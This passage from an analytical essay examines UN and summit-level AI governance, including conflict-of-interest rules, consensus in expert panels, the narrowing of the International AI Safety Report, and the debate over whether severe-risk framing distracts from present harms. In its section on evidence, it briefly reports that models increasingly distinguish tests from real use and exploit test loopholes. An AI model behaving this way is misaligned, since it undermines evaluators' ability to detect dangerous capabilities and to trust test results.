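5. Pool donations so that no government pays for a particular output, and separate the scientific work from the secretariat.

The fifth remedy concerns governments as much as companies. The UN's digital technology office has its own policies to promote, and it coordinates the secretariat, although the Council on Foreign Relations reports that member states had been unwilling to give it that job. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on substance, which already partly limits the office's influence. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's findings are also not subject to UN review or approval. This partly answers Tucker and colleagues' question about whether states can filter the text. It doesn't address concerns about individual members,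 such as the possible conflict that Ukraine raised over an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The fourth remedy would be the easiest to start on, because the UN already collects the information. In a June 2025 draft, the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. In the final resolution, the General Assembly required disclosure and told appointed members to keep their disclosures up to date, but it did not require anyone to publish them.

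Other bodies handle the same problem in different ways. Tucker and colleagues describe the first three in this table:

| Body | What it does about members' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Publishes each member's declaration in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization | Discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
| IPCC | Keeps declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them |
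| EU scientific panel on AI | Bars anyone who works for, or has a contract with, an AI provider |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Requires members to disclose interests, without publishing them |

The comparison with the IPCC supports the critics less than it first appears, since climate scientists' conflict-of-interest declarations are also confidential. But the IPCC has a committee to act on them, which the UN AI panel so far lacks. IPCC member states decide its conflict-of-interest rules in a plenary, while the General Assembly left the AI panel's procedures largely undefined. The European rule would have kept all five company employees off the UN panel, but it would also have excluded people who know how companies build their models.

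Tucker and colleagues disclose their interests at the end of the article. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and their lab has grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. The editor of Tech Policy Press, which published the article, adds that the outlet has received money from the Omidyar Network. The brief disclosure lets readers judge for themselves, and the outlet published a criticism of Omidyar's role despite this funding.

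### What "consensus" means

If a company did influence a panel, members' objections might be one of the few outward signs, so it matters how the panel handles them. "Consensus" can mean that everyone accepts every sentence. This makes a text hard to disown, but it gives each member a veto, so the text may include only claims that nobody opposes. Consensus can also mean broad agreement, which is easier to reach but hides the size of the minority, so a split of 39 to 1 looks the same as 25 to 15. A panel can also agree on a description of the disputes that covers who holds which view, on what evidence, and what would change their minds. This gives policymakers the most information, though a careless description can make a fringe view seem to have the support of half the field.

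The UN panel has a mandate to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. Its members instead claim "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous". They add that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Tucker and colleagues quote this as "no member endorses every point", but the panel's wording would be true even if all 40 members agreed with everything. Readers cannot learn from this disclaimer what the members disagreed on or how many of them did.

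In the panel's defence, its members produced a preliminary report in three months, with one three-day meeting in person and over 60 meetings online. Future briefs could show more of the disagreement. One model is the IPCC, whose authors rate both the strength of the evidence for a finding and the degree of agreement among experts. Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested another model, an advisory council that would review the annual report and could add footnotes to it.

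### One dissent among 32 advisers

Bengio's interim report comes closer to mapping the disagreements. He and the other contributors wrote that they still disagreed on questions "minor and major". On the pace of progress, for example, some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. These passages don't name who held each view.

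After the chair had tried to bring the Expert Advisory Panel to agreement, its 32 members could ask for any remaining objections to appear, with their names, on a page headed "Differing views". Only Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland did so. In his first entry, he objected that the tone was excessively negative and could leave the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever people did. In his second, he asked for more on the social effects of generative AI, including on education and democracy, and called the absence of human rights assessments a significant omission.

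One government nominee made both objections, although industry groups often complain of negativity and human rights groups often complain of neglect. Much like the ethics scholars, he also wanted the next edition to cover regulation along with technical solutions.

The 31 members who recorded no dissent may have had different reasons. Some may have agreed with the text, or Bengio may already have accepted their comments. Others were officials in government ministries, who may have preferred to object in private. Their silence therefore cannot be counted as 31 votes in favour. Only members of the Expert Advisory Panel could record a dissent. Nelson, Narayanan and Marda, who were among the most likely to share the critics' concerns, were senior advisers and did not have that option. One recorded dissent shows at most that the rule worked for the person who used it.

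The 2026 edition's table of contents doesn't list a "Differing views" page. Bengio and colleagues say that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair or any individual writer or adviser, but readers can't tell from this whether any adviser objected to the narrower scope.

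## Which risks the reports put first

The narrower scope of the 2026 Safety Report is the best evidence critics have for their complaint about priorities. That complaint is an argument in three steps:

1. The reports and summits put severe future risks first.
2. Those risks are speculative.
3. Attention to them takes attention away from present harms.

Without the last step, the experts may be wasting some effort on remote dangers, but they aren't making things worse for someone wrongly refused a bank loan.

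### What the contents pages show

The complaint does not describe the first two editions well. Bengio's interim report has 13 sections on separate risks, including bias, the global AI divide, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. A later section covers methods for making models fairer. The January 2025 edition covers the same range of risks. Judging by the page numbers in its table of contents, it has 11 pages on the environment, more than on any other risk, and ten on loss of control.

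In 2026, Bengio and colleagues cut the 13 sections to eight. They removed six and added one on human autonomy, which covers AI companions and the effect of AI on critical thinking. Their footnote about the change gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples, but omits the other two, the divide in AI research and market concentration, which matter a great deal to Global South governments and to critics of the big technology companies. Bengio and colleagues still touch on inequality between countries, for example by reporting that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week but that adoption probably remains below 10 per cent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

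| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sections on separate risks | 13 | 8 |
| Pages in those sections | 87 | 51 |
| Pages on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control | 26 | 22 |
| Share of the risk pages | 30% | 43% |
| Pages on the six subjects later removed | 38 | 0 |

These rough page counts show that the severe risks now take up a larger share of a shorter text. The discussion of loss of control did not get longer.

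Bengio gives two main reasons for narrowing the report. He says that a careful summary is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower report complements the work of other bodies, including the UN panel. The first reason is good, since a minister may learn little from another summary of research on biased hiring software. The second, like the British officials' argument at Bletchley, depends on the other bodies doing the work. The report uses evidence published before December 2025, but the General Assembly didn't appoint the UN panel's members until 12 February 2026.

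The writers also explain that governments wanted the report so that institutions could act on risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood", which is hard to do with six subjects missing. A minister who wants to compare AI-assisted cyberattacks with discrimination by a welfare system will find a section on cyberattacks but none on discrimination.

### What "speculative" means

Some critics go much further than calling severe risks uncertain. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay replying to these critics, quotes a *Nature* editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and a *Washington Post* article calling existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk".

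"Speculative" can mean that nobody has observed a harm yet, that experts disagree about how likely it is, or that there is no evidence for it. The first two can be true when there is evidence. For example, a dam that has never burst can have cracks that engineers can measure, even if they disagree about how long it will last.

The evidence that Bengio and colleagues collected for the 2026 edition varies a lot from risk to risk:

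- **Scams, blackmail and fake intimate images.** People already suffer these harms, but there is little systematic data on how common or how severe they are.
- **Cyberattacks.** Attackers already use AI. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more.
- **Manipulation.** In experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. Real cases exist but are not yet widespread.
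- **Loss of control.** Nobody has observed this. The writers judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities, but it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

The word "speculative" fits loss of control much better than cyberattacks, though critics and defenders often group the two together. Even loss of control has some evidence behind it, although it is indirect. If models can recognise a test, developers may miss a dangerous capability.

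In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a critique from the University of Tunis, El Louadi (2025) examines two publications that he says predict superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Bengio and colleagues make no such prediction, so refuting it would leave most of their report unaffected.

Biological weapons are a harder case. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 had not been able to rule out a danger, but had not confirmed one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet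 and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters had overestimated both success rates, predicting 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it.

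However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues estimate that they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In a later analysis of all the tasks together, AI raised the success rate on a typical task by an estimated factor of about 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

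The trial supports critics who think experts overestimated how much those models would help a novice, but not the claim that there is no evidence for the risk. It provides little information about models released since then or about people with more training.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the last step of the critics' argument, that talk of existential risk draws the public's attention away from immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT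 had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

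One result suggested that headlines about existential risk distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third experiment had more participants and found no such drop.

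A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, said this meant the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Her wording is better because the experiments measured what people thought after reading five headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. The experiments also had no participants living in the Global South.

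More importantly, many critics are complaining about officials, funders and editors, who have limited time, money and space. A voter can worry about bias and extinction at once, but a government that devotes its only summit of the year to one has less time for the other. Hoes and Gilardi did not study budgets or agendas. The Safety Report's sections on severe risks didn't grow when the sections on other risks disappeared, which is some evidence that one didn't simply replace the other, but page counts don't show where research money went.

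### Model risks and deployment risks

Critics can also object to the priorities based on where risks come from, rather than whether a harm is present or speculative. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help with a cyberattack. Deployment risks arise when institutions use a system on particular people, as when a credit-scoring system excludes informal workers or a welfare system offers no way to appeal.

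A model can pass every frontier safety test and still harm patients who speak a language that nobody tested it in. Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and serves on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, cites the UN panel's finding that systems have mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. She also points out that many safety rules depend on working institutions. A company's transparency report is much less useful where no court, regulator or newspaper can act on it.

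Orembo calls the frontier risks legitimate concerns, so her argument is mainly about what goes unmeasured. It partly resembles Dobbe's view that safety is a property of a whole system. Her two categories overlap, however, because a bad translation is also a flaw in the model, and a laboratory could detect it before release if it employed someone who spoke the language. She proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union because few of Africa's 54 countries could build one alone.

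Some defenders of safety work think that poorer countries have the most to gain from it. In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (roughly, the Global South), Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue that people adopt a technology when they trust it, as Kenyans did with the mobile payment service M-PESA. They also argue that countries with fewer resources will find it harder to recover from a shock.

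Their evidence is uneven. They cite an estimate that cybercrime cost African countries $4.12 billion in 2021, or 10 per cent of GDP, but the two figures can't both be right, because the continent's annual output is in the trillions. A better example is the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, which hit more than 20 government agencies and cost about 2.4 per cent of a year's GDP. The attack doesn't show what difference AI makes, but if AI makes such attacks easier, the Costa Rican government has good reason to care about a frontier risk.

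The critics also disagree about what should come first. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* questions ranking existential risk above everything else, but also finds that a focus on immediate harms does not adequately describe the Global South's prospects. In *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, written for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, Danish (2026) asks the panel to study who gains economically from AI, how much value companies extract from poorer countries' data, and how those countries can get access to frontier models. Many AI ethics scholars would be uneasy about that last request. Birhane, in *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, criticises programmes that try to help the public by giving it more AI.

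Others think that one word should not cover all these problems. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about extinction, says that making bank loans fair and stopping AI from killing everyone are different projects and need different names. Albergotti compares the broad definition to asking America's workplace safety agency to also handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. He also worries that political fights over bias will damage work on bioweapon risks. Nelson replies in the same article that AI safety always had a broad meaning and that the British government narrowed it.

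Kasirzadeh's *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025) partly supports Nelson. She and a colleague reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023 and found that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. About two thirds of the papers proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk. Kasirzadeh wants a broad agenda that still includes catastrophic risks, and she later helped write the narrower 2026 Safety Report.

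Yudkowsky is right that different problems need different specialists. But separate names help only if the problems outside "AI safety" get comparable institutions of their own. The later summits also showed that a narrow meaning of the term gives less political protection than Albergotti hoped.

### Paris and New Delhi

If attention to severe risks kept present harms off the agenda, present harms should have received more attention once the summits shifted away from severe risks. The Paris and New Delhi summits are only a rough test of this, because the hosts and the American government also changed.

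Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the joint statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), held in Paris that February. The statement gave priority to access to AI, work, sustainability and avoiding market concentration. It also mentioned human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity. On safety, it praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

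The Paris summit was much closer to what the signatories of the October 2023 letter had wanted, and Birhane, who spoke there, called its participants and themes progress. But she heard hardly any discussion of corporate power, state surveillance or military domination through AI. In *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*, the directors of the AI Now Institute warned that the "false urgency" of an AI arms race would push the public interest aside in favour of industry. They thought the discussions of work relied too much on retraining, when workers should have a decisive say in whether employers use these systems at all. They also thought participants too often treated AI as a tool for sustainability and ignored its own effects on the climate.

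Access Now's *AI Action Summit* described a governance debate dominated by calls for deregulation and "innovation at all costs". According to TEDIC's *AI Action Summit*, the African Union was prominent at the summit, but Latin America was largely absent, and few civil society groups from the Global Majority took part.

The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was the first of these summits held in the Global South and the first that people could attend without an invitation. The organisers recorded 600,000 participants. Eighty-seven countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, endorsed the summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026), which covers access to AI, skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. In it, they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The words "safety", "risk", "bias" and "rights" do not appear in the declaration.

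Many more countries thus agreed on a text that required less of them. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* welcomed the more representative group of signatories, but called the governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin". It noted that participants had dedicated $250 billion to infrastructure and research, and that the meeting had produced no new coalition of governments. The Paris summit had at least produced a $400 million investment in public-interest AI and a coalition on AI's environmental effects.

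Okolo, who had criticised the Western view of safety a year earlier, also criticised the agenda that replaced it. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, written for Brookings, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) saw the New Delhi summit as a continuation of the Paris one, with a clear move away from governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions. They noted that the dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, and that civil society had no place in the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended. According to an analysis of the 793 public events quoted in The Federal's *India AI Impact Summit 2026, Delhi*, government bodies helped to organise about 40 per cent and companies and industry associations another 35 per cent.

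A month before the summit, the AI Now Institute complained that formal commitments at earlier summits covered a narrow band of future risks, but also that the original focus on safety had become diluted. Afterwards, in *Beyond Impact Lingo*, part of an AI Now series, Deshmukh and Samdub (2026) found the new commitments vague and mostly about adoption. They still thought "impact" was a slightly better starting point than talk of superintelligence, because it at least refers to people's needs. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) called the whole series of summits largely irrelevant to binding protections for human rights.

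The two summits are therefore evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. Severe risks were no longer at the top of the agenda, and present harms gained some attention in Paris, but investment and adoption gained much more. Governments in the Global South were partly responsible, since many of them want AI for economic growth. Wiaterek and colleagues describe similar optimism in the declaration from a 2025 AI summit in Kigali, which gave comparatively little attention to systemic risk.

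Some critics have since come to view Bletchley more favorably. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk*, written from a Global South perspective, says participants there agreed that governments should presume a model dangerous until someone has shown it to be safe, and regrets that this principle has been lost. Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* concedes that Bletchley was exclusive, but argues that it came closer than any later summit to concrete government commitments with real requirements for technology companies.
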